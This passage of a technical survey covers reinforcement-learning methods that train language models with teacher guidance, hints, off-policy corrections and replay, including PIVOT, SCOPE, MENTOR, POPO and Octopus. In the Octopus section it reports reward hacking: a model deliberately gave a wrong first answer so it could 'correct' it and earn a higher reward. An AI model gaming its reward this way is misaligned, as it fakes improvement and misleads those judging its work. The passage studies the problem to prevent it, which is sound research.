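$$\pi_t=\beta_t\,\pi^*+(1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t$$

The expert acts with probability $\beta_t$, which usually starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and the learner acts the rest of the time. The expert also labels every state visited with the action it would have taken there, and the learner then trains on all the labels collected so far. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) contrasts this reuse of earlier data with most RL methods, which train only on fresh data.

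The expert supplies all the labels, while the states increasingly come from the learner. Ross and colleagues prove that, under some additional assumptions, DAgger finds a policy that performs well in the states it reaches. DAgger also beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

A teacher can score the tokens of an attempt without changing them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration for this approach. If the teacher instead writes some of the tokens, it changes the text so far, which is the language model's state. This can help the model reach a correct answer or recover from unsafe reasoning, but the attempt is no longer a sample from the model's own distribution.

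### The student starts, the teacher takes over and the student finishes

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, build an attempt in three parts. The model being trained (the student) writes an opening $u$, a stronger teacher writes a segment $v$ of limited length, and the student writes the ending $w$. With $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the student at sampling time and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the attempt has probability

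$$P(u,v,w\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(u\mid x)\;\pi_T(v\mid x,u)\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(w\mid x,u,v)$$

If we divide the student's own probability for the same text by this, the student's parts cancel and only the teacher's segment remains:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(u,v,w\mid x)}{P(u,v,w\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(v\mid x,u)}{\pi_T(v\mid x,u)}$$

This is the exact importance weight before any update. Like any product of thousands of token ratios, it varies too much to be useful.

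PIVOT doesn't use this weight. For each problem, the student makes six attempts alone and two with the teacher's help, and all eight form one GRPO group. For every token, including those the teacher wrote, the ratio is the current student's probability divided by the student's probability at sampling time, so it starts at 1. If both assisted attempts succeed and the other six fail, every token in the assisted attempts, including the teacher's, gets an advantage of +1.73.

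A second loss applies only to the teacher's tokens, where it pulls the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Its weight starts at 0.1 and falls to zero during training. This loss doesn't depend on the reward, so the student learns from the teacher's segments even if all eight attempts fail. The two losses can conflict when an assisted attempt fails and others succeed, because GRPO then makes the teacher's tokens less likely while the second loss makes the student more like the teacher.

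### What PIVOT achieved

In the logic experiments, Qwen3-1.7B trained on three grid puzzles it could almost never solve. In the mathematics experiments, Qwen3-4B trained mostly on problems it had failed in all eight test attempts. The teacher in both, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, took over after 512 tokens and wrote up to 4,096 tokens for puzzles and 8,192 for mathematics, half the maximum response length in each case.

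The table gives average accuracy in percent, without the teacher's help. "Hard mathematics" is a held-out set from the training source. In KDRL, the teacher only scores the student's tokens. The last two rows differ in how they measure the distance between student and teacher.

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu | Hard mathematics | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
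| Starting model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 60.9 | 49.2 | 88.7 |
| Ordinary RL | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 60.6 | 49.7 | 94.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 39.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 49.2 | 90.0 |
| LUFFY | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 60.7 | 46.9 | 90.6 |
| POPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 46.6 | 94.2 |
| KDRL | 41.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |
| PIVOT, forward KL | 50.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 22.5 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 95.4 |
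| PIVOT, reverse KL | 72.9 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 23.1 | 62.2 | 52.1 | 95.3 |

PIVOT's lead is large on the puzzles but much smaller in mathematics, at 2.4 points over ordinary RL on the hard set and about one point on MATH500. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the better version solved only one more problem than the starting model on each AIME contest.

POPE failed on the puzzles even though it also showed the student half-finished solutions. Using only prefixes from correct solutions barely helped on Survo, raising accuracy from 0.03% to 0.14%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a student may not learn to write a prefix by practising what comes after it. Their results fit that conclusion, but their test was short. Each puzzle run made three passes through 2,000 problems, or about 94 batches of 64, while PrefixRL needed hundreds of updates for transfer from long prefixes. POPE did beat ordinary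 RL on the hard set in the mathematics run, which had about 470 batches.

### Where the teacher should enter

Using forward KL, Yang and colleagues varied how much the student wrote before the teacher took over. On Minesweeper, accuracy was 14.8% when the teacher began the attempt, 19.3% when it took over after 512 tokens, 17.9% after 1,024 and 12.5% after 2,048. On Kakurasu, accuracy was 0.6% when the teacher began the attempt and between 3.3% and 3.8% when it took over later.

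Early tokens often restate the problem, so a later segment may simply contain more useful reasoning. To test this, Yang and colleagues had the teacher write the opening instead of the student and left the rest of the attempt unchanged. Performance on Minesweeper fell substantially. We would expect this from DAgger, because the teacher's help is more useful in situations that the student creates.

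The evidence from Survo is less clear. The later entry points all scored 50–52%, against 45.9% for the early one. But a separate run that trained on teacher-written prefixes with the same forward KL loss scored 59.1%. Those prefixes may have come only from correct solutions, which would make the comparison unequal.

If the teacher enters too late, the student can run out of tokens before it finishes. The researchers tested three entry points on one Survo puzzle, which asks for numbers that make each row and column add up to a given total, and sampled four endings from each hand-off. When the teacher began the attempt, it passed on a grid with 2 of 10 cells solved and a new notation, and the student failed all four times. When the teacher took over after 512 tokens, it solved every cell and the student succeeded all four times. When it took over after 2,048 tokens, the student filled in the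 last cells but reached the length limit before giving its answer.

In the successful attempt, the teacher did all the solving, and the student only checked the grid and wrote it out. Such an attempt is close to a complete expert solution with an opening written by the student. Its main advantage over an ordinary expert solution is that the teacher worked from the student's notation.

### Which distance to minimise, and how to spend the teacher's tokens

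Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution and reverse KL over the student's. Suppose the teacher assigns equal probability to two good next tokens and a probability of 0.0001 to a mistaken one. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two students.

| Student's probabilities for the two good tokens and the mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0001 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
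| 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.34 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good options, even though it makes the mistake a fifth of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that has settled on one good option. A student that almost never succeeds may benefit most from learning one reliable approach, which would explain why reverse KL did better on the puzzles, averaging 35.6% against 24.5%. Forward KL did slightly better on the three general mathematics benchmarks, where the student was already fairly good. Yang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't measure how many approaches the student used.

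A larger teacher, with 30 billion parameters, raised accuracy on Minesweeper from 19.3% to 40.1%. Spreading the same number of teacher tokens over more attempts lowered accuracy on Survo, from 50.7% with two segments of about 4,000 tokens to 43.5% with four of about 2,000 and 33.5% with eight of about 1,000. Short segments may end before the teacher has made useful progress. But if the group size stayed at eight, the student made no attempts alone in the eight-segment setting, so segment length may not be the only cause.

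### How much does each correction cost?

*PIVOT* doesn't measure how far the teacher's text lies from the student's distribution. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, do this for on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of a reward. For an attempt of $N$ tokens in which the teacher wrote the tokens in the set $\mathcal{V}$, they define the off-policy load as

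$$L_{\mathrm{off}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{V}}\big[\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]$$

with both probabilities taken given the text before the token. The load is the fraction of tokens that the teacher wrote, multiplied by the average gap in log-probability on those tokens. If the teacher writes 100 tokens out of 1,000 and finds each one twice as likely as the student does, the load is $0.1\times\ln 2\approx 0.069$.

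The load also gives the exact importance weight of the whole attempt, $e^{-N L_{\mathrm{off}}}$, which in this example is $2^{-100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. A load that looks small per token can therefore rule out exact correction.

Wang and colleagues let the teacher write increasing amounts of text in attempts by a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Accuracy and load both rose steeply at first and then more slowly, each roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount. They conclude that a little intervention recovers much of the attainable quality but already adds substantial off-policy load. If both grow logarithmically, one is a linear function of the other, so each extra point of accuracy adds about the same load however much the teacher has already written.

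The amount of help should be judged by what the student learns. With responses limited to 515 tokens, the student's accuracy peaked at 67.0% without intervention, 68.5% with an intervention level of 15.6%, and 64.5% with a level of 31.5%. However, the student with the heaviest intervention kept the largest share of its peak accuracy by the end of training, about 2.25 times the share kept without a teacher. A limit of 515 tokens is very short for mathematical reasoning, so these levels may not suit ordinary training.

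MAESTRO, the method in the same paper, adjusts the teacher's help during the attempt. After each paragraph, it measures how much the two models' preferred next tokens differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over, and it writes more paragraphs when the difference is larger. The teacher can take over at most twice per attempt.

A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with MAESTRO averaged 47.1% over eight mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 41.2%, and Relay-OPD, whose teacher writes a preset number of paragraphs, reached 45.2%. MAESTRO scored 45.1% when its teacher wrote a fixed amount, so most of its lead over Relay-OPD seems to come from adjusting that amount. The teacher's share of the text fell from about 16% to 5% during training.

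MAESTRO ends the attempt after the teacher's last segment, which made the average training response about two-thirds shorter than in ordinary distillation. PIVOT can't stop there, because its attempts need a final answer to earn a reward.

### Rewriting an attempt from its first wrong step

A failed attempt may be correct for most of its length, but GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOPE, a method meant to keep the correct part. SCOPE uses a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct, and cuts the attempt before the first step that scores 0.5 or less. DeepSeek-R1 then writes the rest, whereas in PIVOT the student resumes after the correction.

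SCOPE repairs one failed attempt per group, favouring attempts of typical length that stay correct the longest. It does so only when at least two attempts have failed, because repairing the only failure would make every attempt in the group correct and leave GRPO no difference in reward to learn from.

The student's steps get the usual clipped GRPO loss. R1's tokens get a supervised loss multiplied by the advantage and by $p/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the student's probability for the token. If the trainer treats this factor as a constant, a token with $p=0.01$ gets a weight of about 0.01 and one with $p=0.9$ gets 0.47. Ren and colleagues say they follow LUFFY here, but LUFFY used a similar expression in a different place, which gave the most weight to fairly unlikely tokens. SCOPE gives more weight to tokens to which the student already assigns high probability, as LUFFY did before it added its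 shaping function.

The student's steps are kept, but their credit is still off-policy. They get a positive advantage because R1 could finish from them, although the student had failed to. A step that only R1 can build on gets as much credit as one from which the student could reach the answer. PIVOT has a milder version of this problem, since its student must at least complete the attempt.

After training with SCOPE on 8,523 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.6% across six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 39.2% with ordinary RL, 43.4% with LUFFY and 44.8% with ReLIFT. Using the process reward model's scores directly as rewards gave 37.7%, so locating the error helped only when combined with the correction. With a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model trained with SCOPE still averaged 44.6%.

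Ren and colleagues also report that repairing an attempt beats replacing it completely, which scored 43.4%. The replacement scores match LUFFY's on all six benchmarks, so they appear to come from the same run. LUFFY adds an expert solution to every group and weights its tokens differently, so the 3.2-point gap can't be attributed solely to the student's opening.

### Guidance only at uncertain tokens

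A teacher can also help with single tokens. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an expert is most useful where the student is undecided. Their method, MENTOR, draws each token from a mixture of the two models:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}=(1-w_t)\,\pi_\theta+w_t\,\pi^*,\qquad w_t=\min\!\left(1,\frac{H_t}{\gamma_p}\right)$$

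Here $H_t$ is the student's entropy at that point, and $\gamma_p$ is the entropy that only 5% of tokens exceed. When $H_t$ is above $\gamma_p$, the expert alone chooses the token, and when it is half of $\gamma_p$, the two models have equal influence. When the student is nearly certain, the expert has almost no influence.

Running both models in turn for every token would be slow, so the student proposes several tokens and the expert evaluates them all at once. The software accepts each proposal with probability $\min(1,\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}/\pi_\theta)$. If it rejects one, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the mixture makes more likely than the student does, weighted by the difference. The resulting text follows the mixture distribution exactly. A training step still took 627 seconds, compared with 244 for GRPO.

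MENTOR could calculate the correct token ratio, because the mixture's probability is available for every token. Instead, it uses the student's old probability in the denominator, as PIVOT does, but with different safeguards. A guided attempt gets an advantage of zero unless it scores above the average of the unaided attempts. The weight on guided attempts that do score above that average falls from 1 to 0 over the first 120 steps.

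Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.7% over nine benchmarks with MENTOR, compared with 42.8% for both GRPO and LUFFY. MENTOR outperformed GRPO by 4.3 points on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 3.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. The model trained with MENTOR also copied the expert more selectively than the one trained with LUFFY. It picked up words that introduce a check, such as "verify", but used filler such as "okay" much less.

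The choice of tokens seems to matter. Guidance at uncertain tokens gave 81.4% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 77.6% for random tokens, 77.0% for tokens to which the student had given a low probability, and 76.8% for GRPO. However, the random version followed the expert for a fifth of tokens, so the amount of guidance probably differed as well as its location.

### Blending the two models at every token

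Zhang, Hans and colleagues (2026) blend the models' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, at every token. Unlike MENTOR, their method corrects for the blend with importance sampling, and it reduces the teacher's share during training. Averaging logits penalizes a token that either model gives a very low probability more than averaging probabilities does. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.9. An equal mixture of probabilities would choose that token 45% of the time, but an equal average of logits would choose it only about 9% of the time. The blend therefore stays closer to text the student might write, but it also less often includes steps from the teacher that the student would be unlikely to take.

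Gan and Zhu (2026), in *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging in the post training*, use a similar blend for a different purpose. They average the logits of the model being trained with those of a frozen reference model, such as a supervised fine-tuned one. This keeps the trained model close to the reference and replaces GRPO's KL penalty.

### RAIL leaves the shift uncorrected

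An intervention can redirect attempts without a teacher. In *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train agents with RAIL, a method that returns to an intermediate point in an attempt and has the same model continue from there 4, 8 or 12 more times. RAIL can also change how random those continuations are. A small separate model learns which choices are likely to produce a useful mix of successes and failures.

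RAIL applies the ordinary GRPO update to the resulting attempts as if the model had produced them normally. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the update "should not be interpreted as an unbiased estimator" of the original policy's average. A correction would have to account for the choice of branching point, the number of branches and the altered sampling. The top-p sampling setting removes the least likely tokens, so the support condition fails. Whole-response ratios could also be too noisy to use. The researchers preferred to keep the standard update and study only the choice of samples.

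The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four agent benchmarks. The third row shows the highest score on each benchmark among the other methods that adapt their sampling.

| Method | Operating system | Database | Web shopping | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 25.5 | 55.4 | 36.9 | 80.0 |
| GRPO, 32 attempts | 27.5 | 57.7 | 41.7 | 84.3 |
| Best other adaptive method | 31.3 | 60.3 | 44.3 | 84.5 |
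| RAIL | 33.3 | 61.7 | 45.9 | 86.8 |

RAIL averaged 11 to 13 attempts per task and outperformed GRPO with 32. Any bias in the update did not prevent learning.

The shift is also milder than one caused by a teacher. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At $T = 1.6$, one of RAIL's higher settings, a token that has probability 0.1 and only one alternative is sampled about 20% of the time. The missing ratio would be about 0.5, so the update counts this token roughly twice as much as it should.

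More importantly, the altered distribution changes along with the model. In the two-answer example, a model that is right 99.9% of the time would be wrong about 1.3% of the time at this temperature. The expected push from failures is then about 0.013, compared with 0.001 on-policy and 0.5 from a fixed source that is wrong half the time. As the model stops making a mistake, the mistake also becomes rare in RAIL's samples, so there are far fewer failures to drive the runaway effect that Le Roux and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues also make only one update per batch, so the samples are never stale.

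Leaving out the correction is therefore easiest to defend when the current model writes every token and the trainer uses the samples immediately. With a teacher's text, it is safer to discard failed guided attempts, as MENTOR does. Agrawal et al. and Nath et al. saw training become unstable when they kept such attempts and ignored the hint's effect on the ratio. PIVOT also keeps them, and its training succeeded, but only two of its eight attempts contained teacher text, and its second loss pulled the student towards that text even when an attempt failed.

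Importance ratios would not remove one source of bias in RAIL. During warm-up, RAIL keeps new branches only if they increase the spread of rewards, so a sample's reward helps decide whether it enters training. But the ratios could have partly corrected for the change in temperature. RAIL's most random setting gives every token a nonzero probability, so the trainer could have calculated token ratios there, and a run that used them would have shown how much the bias hurts performance.

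## How can guided and redirected attempts be kept apart from ordinary ones?

PIVOT and Scaf-GRPO score guided attempts and unaided ones in the same group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, four unaided and four with a hint. All four unaided attempts fail, and three of the four hinted ones succeed. The average reward is 3/8 over all eight attempts, 0 over the unaided ones, and 3/4 over the hinted ones. The table gives each attempt's reward minus its baseline, without dividing by the standard deviation.

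| Attempt | One shared baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Four unaided failures | −0.375 each | 0 |
| Three hinted successes | +0.625 each | +0.25 each |
| One hinted failure | −0.375 | −0.75 |

With a shared baseline, an unaided failure gets the same penalty as a hinted failure, although the hinted attempt had an easier task. Separate baselines compare each attempt only with others made under the same conditions. The drawback is that the four unaided attempts, which all failed, again provide no training signal. If all four hinted attempts had succeeded, they would provide none either, whereas a shared baseline would still give +0.5 to the successes and −0.5 to the failures.

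### What a shared baseline adds

The two columns differ because sharing the baseline adds 0.375 to the advantage of every hinted attempt and subtracts 0.375 from that of every unaided one. When the two groups are equal in size, this shift is half the difference between their success rates, so it is largest when the hint raises the success rate most.

The constant's effect depends on which prompt the update uses. If the update keeps the hint in the prompt, each half consists of on-policy samples for its own prompt, so the constant acts like any other baseline. It adds noise but no bias, because it cancels out over many samples. In a single group of four it doesn't cancel, and the update pushes the model away from four particular failures without indicating what to do instead.

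If the update drops the hint, the hinted attempts no longer come from the distribution that the trainer is updating, and the constant does not cancel. Cao and colleagues showed that lowering a baseline is the same as adding supervised fine-tuning, weighted by the size of the reduction. Here the shared baseline is 0.375 below the hinted group's own average, so it also trains the model, with weight 0.375, to imitate all four hinted attempts, including the one that failed.

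That imitation may be useful, since Arnal and colleagues needed a slightly lowered baseline to keep training on old samples from collapsing. Separate baselines put the hinted group back at its own average, which doubles the penalty on the hinted failure in the example from 0.375 to 0.75. Failures that the unaided model would rarely produce are also the most likely to cause runaway updates. A trainer who separates the baselines and drops the hint therefore needs another protection, such as a correction back to the plain prompt.

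### A group for each prompt

*The Model Knows Another Way* combines separate baselines with such a correction. Its method, Problem-Strategy Rollout Allocation (PSRA), is based on the idea that a model often fails every attempt because it keeps trying the same approach. The researchers clustered the starting model's attempts by their internal representations and found seven candidate strategies. They kept the five that a short instruction could reliably bring out, including setting up equations and working backwards from the conditions the answer must satisfy. The instructions contain nothing specific to the problem.

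Each problem has six versions of the prompt, one plain and one for each of five strategies. The model makes two attempts with each version, and the trainer then distributes an average of ten more per problem. Attempts made with the same version form a group with its own average and standard deviation. The trainer discards any group in which all the rewards are equal.

The ten extra attempts are meant to reduce the number of discarded groups. PSRA estimates each version's success rate from the difficulty of the problem, the strategy's record so far, and which approaches the model hasn't yet tried. It gives this estimate the weight of four attempts and updates it with the results of the first two. If the initial estimate is 25% and both attempts fail, the chance of at least one success in six more attempts is 55%. If the initial estimate is 5%, it is only 14%, so the extra attempts go to the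 version with the higher estimate.

A version with one success and one failure already counts as informative, so the allocation rule assigns no value to sampling it again. Its baseline then comes from only two attempts. After division by the standard deviation, the success gets +1 and the failure −1, whether the true success rate is 10% or 90%. Splitting the baseline makes the comparison fairer but noisier, since ordinary GRPO with the same budget would compute its baseline from about 22 attempts.

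PSRA corrects for guidance by giving each guided attempt a single off-context weight, limited to between 1/2 and 2. If the probability with the instruction differs consistently from the probability without it by 1% per token, the weight reaches a limit after 70 tokens, and responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Text that the model wrote under an instruction is usually more likely with the instruction than without it, so most guided attempts probably get a weight of exactly 1/2. If so, the correction does little more than halve the guided part of the update.

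Successes keep at least half of their credit, however much the instruction helped, so much of the shift remains. This is probably an advantage on a hard problem, because exact weights would leave successes with very little credit.

PSRA also adds a loss, with a weight of 0.3, that trains on the guided attempts under their own strategy prompts. During ordinary RL, some instructions stopped affecting the model before it had begun to use the strategy unprompted. The extra loss is meant to keep the instructions working long enough to be useful. Without it, entropy fell faster, more groups had uniform rewards, and final performance was weaker.

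Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 36.9% on mathematics benchmarks after training with PSRA, compared with 34.6% for GRPO and 35.7% for HINT, the best of the other guidance methods. Each method used about 22 attempts per problem. On problems that the starting model had failed 16 times, the model solved 26% after training with PSRA and 17% after training with GRPO.

None of the experiments compares separate baselines with a shared one. The ablations vary the number of strategies, the allocation of attempts and the extra loss. Distributing the ten extra attempts at random gave 35.6%, slightly below the 35.9% without them. The closest test of the method's other parts is a run that replaced the strategies found in the model's own attempts with five generic instructions, such as making a plan first. It scored 34.9%, only 0.3 points above GRPO. If that run kept the rest of the method, then separate baselines,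 the correction and the allocation rule together add little without well-chosen strategies.

*Beacon* uses separate groups to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can write code to inspect them. The model first makes eight attempts. If they all fail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the problem with code, and the trainer checks the result. Gemini then turns the correct solution into a hint that leaves out the answer. The model makes eight more attempts with the hint, which have their own average and standard deviation. The update drops the hint and uses the off-context ratio for each token, but this leaves the state-distribution gap uncorrected.

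Because a tenth of the reward here depends on formatting, separate normalisation can give formatting as much influence as correctness when all the unaided answers are wrong, unless the trainer discards such groups. Suppose all eight unaided answers are wrong but seven are correctly formatted. Those seven get a reward of 0.1 and the eighth gets 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, exactly as if the seven had solved the problem and the eighth had not. In a group that also contained hinted successes, the same difference in formatting would hardly matter.

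Adding the hint mechanism raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6% with an ordinary reward, and from 57.8% to 59.0% with a reward that also discourages unnecessary use of code. Both comparisons add the hints, the additional attempts and the separate groups all at once, so they don't show what separating the groups contributes.

### Smaller weights and wider limits

A trainer can keep one baseline for all attempts and change how much the guided ones count. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with EDEN, a method that redirects attempts without a hint. A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. EDEN adds random noise to the embedding of a token from the model's vocabulary and appends the resulting vector to the prompt. The model makes 12 ordinary attempts and four with the extra vector, and all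 16 share a baseline.

The trainer ranks the perturbed attempts in the whole batch by the absolute size of their advantages and discards the lower half. It halves the advantages of those that remain and computes the update without the extra vector. It doesn't use an importance ratio to correct for the perturbation. Halving the advantages halves any bias from these attempts but doesn't change its direction.

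The ranking favours rare outcomes. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, it has an advantage of about +3.87, while each failure has −0.26. This helps if the perturbation led the model to a solution it would otherwise have missed. But if only one of the 16 fails, that failure has an advantage of −3.87 and is just as likely to be kept. If the noise caused it, the trainer pushes the model away from a mistake that it might never make on its own. This risk is smaller than with a fixed outside source because the current model writes the perturbed attempts, as in RAIL.

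EDEN's results depended on filtering out some perturbed attempts. On two benchmarks, Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 47.0% accuracy with the filter, 45.6% without it, and 45.9% with GRPO. Without the filter, the gradient's size also spiked frequently during training. Raising the number of perturbed attempts from four to eight brought accuracy back down to GRPO's level. Liu and colleagues tested only half weight, so there is no evidence that it is better than full weight.

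The method as a whole did improve on GRPO. Over three training runs of the smallest model, greedy accuracy (always choosing the most likely token) rose from 45.5% to 48.0%, a gain larger than the variation between runs. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy accuracy rose only from 64.9% to 65.5%, but pass@8 rose from 74.4% to 78.0%.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and gives guided successes more influence than ordinary ones. It collects short lessons from an agent's earlier attempts, such as checking a function's documentation before calling it. Half of the attempts at each task have relevant lessons in the prompt. The trainer computes one baseline for all attempts and deletes the lessons before the update so that the model doesn't memorise them.

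The shared baseline probably does little harm here. Before any training, lessons raised the average success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 25.2% to 30.9%. With rewards of 0 and 1, that gap would add only about 0.03 to each guided attempt, compared with 0.375 in the opening example.

Zhai and colleagues separate the two kinds of attempt by clipping them differently. In an ordinary success, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.28. For a guided success, they raise this limit to 1.6. The next table shows average success rates in percent on development tasks from two agent benchmarks, AppWorld (where agents operate simulated apps) and BFCL.

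| Training | AppWorld | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 51.5 | 62.8 | 57.2 |
| With lessons, same limit for all attempts | 53.1 | 60.3 | 56.7 |
| With lessons, wider limit for guided successes | 64.7 | 65.3 | 65.0 |

The last two rows differ only in the limit, so comparing them directly tests the effect of treating guided attempts differently. Guided attempts did not help on average under the ordinary limit, but widening it added 8.3 points. Limits above 1.6 sped up learning over the first 20 steps but led to worse results by step 80.

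The benefit appears smaller in the main results, where the complete mechanism, including the wider limit, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average from 52.3% to 54.1% and a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 36.1% to 39.8%.

The effect of the wider limit depends on whether the prompt in the ratio's denominator includes the lessons, which the paper's formula does not specify. If the prompt omits them, the ratio starts at 1, and the wider limit lets the model imitate guided successes more closely. If the prompt includes them, the ratio starts above 1.28 for some tokens in guided successes, and the wider limit restores the gradient for those tokens. In both cases, the shift remains uncorrected because the update still trains the model on text that followed from lessons it will not see in use.

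### Training on only part of an attempt

Sometimes only part of an attempt is worth learning from. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, want a model to give an answer, write a marker, and then give a second answer that corrects any mistake in the first. Ordinary RL rarely provides examples of such corrections. Even with a prompt that encouraged self-correction, fewer than 1% of attempts went from a wrong answer to a right one.

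The Octopus method builds new examples by recombining attempts the model has already made. Each attempt contains a first and a second answer, and any first answer can be paired with any second, so eight attempts give 64 possible pairs. The method keeps the eight original pairs and adds eight new ones, chosen so that the group has similar numbers of successes and failures. Among the successes, it prioritizes pairs that go from wrong to right.

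The second answer in a new pair was originally written after a different first answer. The importance ratio does not correct for this, because both the current and the old probability of the second answer are calculated given its new partner. The ratio therefore starts at 1 however poorly the two answers fit together. Ding and colleagues reduce the mismatch beforehand by using supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write a complete second answer that can stand alone. Training still collapsed when they allowed first and second answers to swap places, which they attribute to the different distributions of the two kinds of answer.

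Even with a well-matched pair, rewarding a correction also reinforces the wrong first answer if the update covers the whole response. The reward is 1 for going from wrong to right, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for going from right to wrong. In a run without recombined pairs or masks, the model began to exploit this reward scheme after about 200 steps. In one example, it correctly worked out a length of 10, which was option B, but gave D as its first answer and then "corrected" it to B.

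In the first stage of training, Octopus masks the whole first answer so that the reward affects only the second, and a KL penalty keeps the first answers close to the reference model's. The next stage removes the penalty. It unmasks the first answer only if both answers are right or both are wrong, so that the reward has the same meaning for both.

This rule has its own selection effect. It penalises a wrong first answer only if the second answer is wrong too, so as the model gets better at correcting itself, more of its initial mistakes go unpenalised.

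The complete Octopus method averaged 71.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.8% without its first stage. This drop is evidence for masking, although removing the stage also removes its KL penalty. The selective mask in the later stage was not tested separately. Removing recombination lowered accuracy further, to 67.4%, and using random pairs lowered it to 68.6%. The best ordinary RL run, which sampled 16 real attempts per problem, reached 70.7% but took 1,323 seconds per step, compared with 958 for Octopus.

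### Replaying old groups

A trainer can also separate stale attempts from fresh ones. POPO, the method in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), keeps stale attempts in a separate buffer. It discards new groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and replaces them in the batch with the most recent mixed groups from earlier steps.

POPO stores and replays whole groups, so all the attempts in a group come from the same version of the model, and their average reward is a proper baseline for that version. Many older methods instead insert a single stored success into a new group, which mixes attempts from different versions. The trainer also chose that success for its reward, so the probability that it enters training differs from the probability recorded when the model wrote it.

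For fresh samples, GRPO's ratio does two jobs. It corrects for the policy that wrote the attempt, and the clip uses it to limit how far the update moves the current policy. For an old sample these involve two different policies, so Mao and colleagues split the ratio. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the policy that wrote the attempt, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the policy at the start of the present update, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy as the update changes it. For each token,

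$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\pi_\beta}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

POPO clips only the last factor and uses the other as a fixed weight. Suppose a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote it and has 0.3 now. The combined ratio is 1.5, so an ordinary clip at 1.2 removes the token's gradient before the update has changed anything. POPO instead gives the token a weight of 1.5 and keeps its gradient until its probability reaches 0.36.

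The combined ratio can also allow too large an update. If the token's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, an ordinary clip lets a single update raise it to 0.36, an increase of 80%, while the split limits it to 0.24.

The ratio can be split in the same way for hints. PSRA does this, with a limited weight for the strategy prompt and an ordinary clipped ratio under the plain prompt. *Beacon* and Off-Context GRPO instead clip the combined ratio, which removes the gradient from some tokens in hinted successes before the update begins. Splitting the ratio would preserve that gradient.

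POPO still corrects each token separately and relies on recent samples to keep the state-distribution gap small. Mao and colleagues prove that if each update changes every token's probability by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, two policies $n$ updates apart differ by at most $\varepsilon n/2$ in total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of next tokens. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the bound is 0.1 after one update and 1 after ten. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the guarantee is useful only for very recent groups.

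Mao and colleagues report that POPO performs about as well in mathematics, planning and visual geometry as the strongest earlier method, with far fewer new attempts. But POPO can't help with a problem the model has never solved, because that problem has never produced a mixed group to replay.

### Using the solution only to judge the model's own attempts

All the methods so far train on some text that the current model did not write under the prompt it will face in use. A trainer can avoid this by letting the model attempt every problem unaided and showing the solution only to whatever scores the attempts. In self-distillation with privileged information, the scorer is a copy of the same model that can see the solution $h$. Token $y_t$ of an unaided attempt gets the score

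$$a_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here the two probabilities score attempts that the model made without a hint, whereas the off-context ratio uses them to reweight attempts that it made with one.

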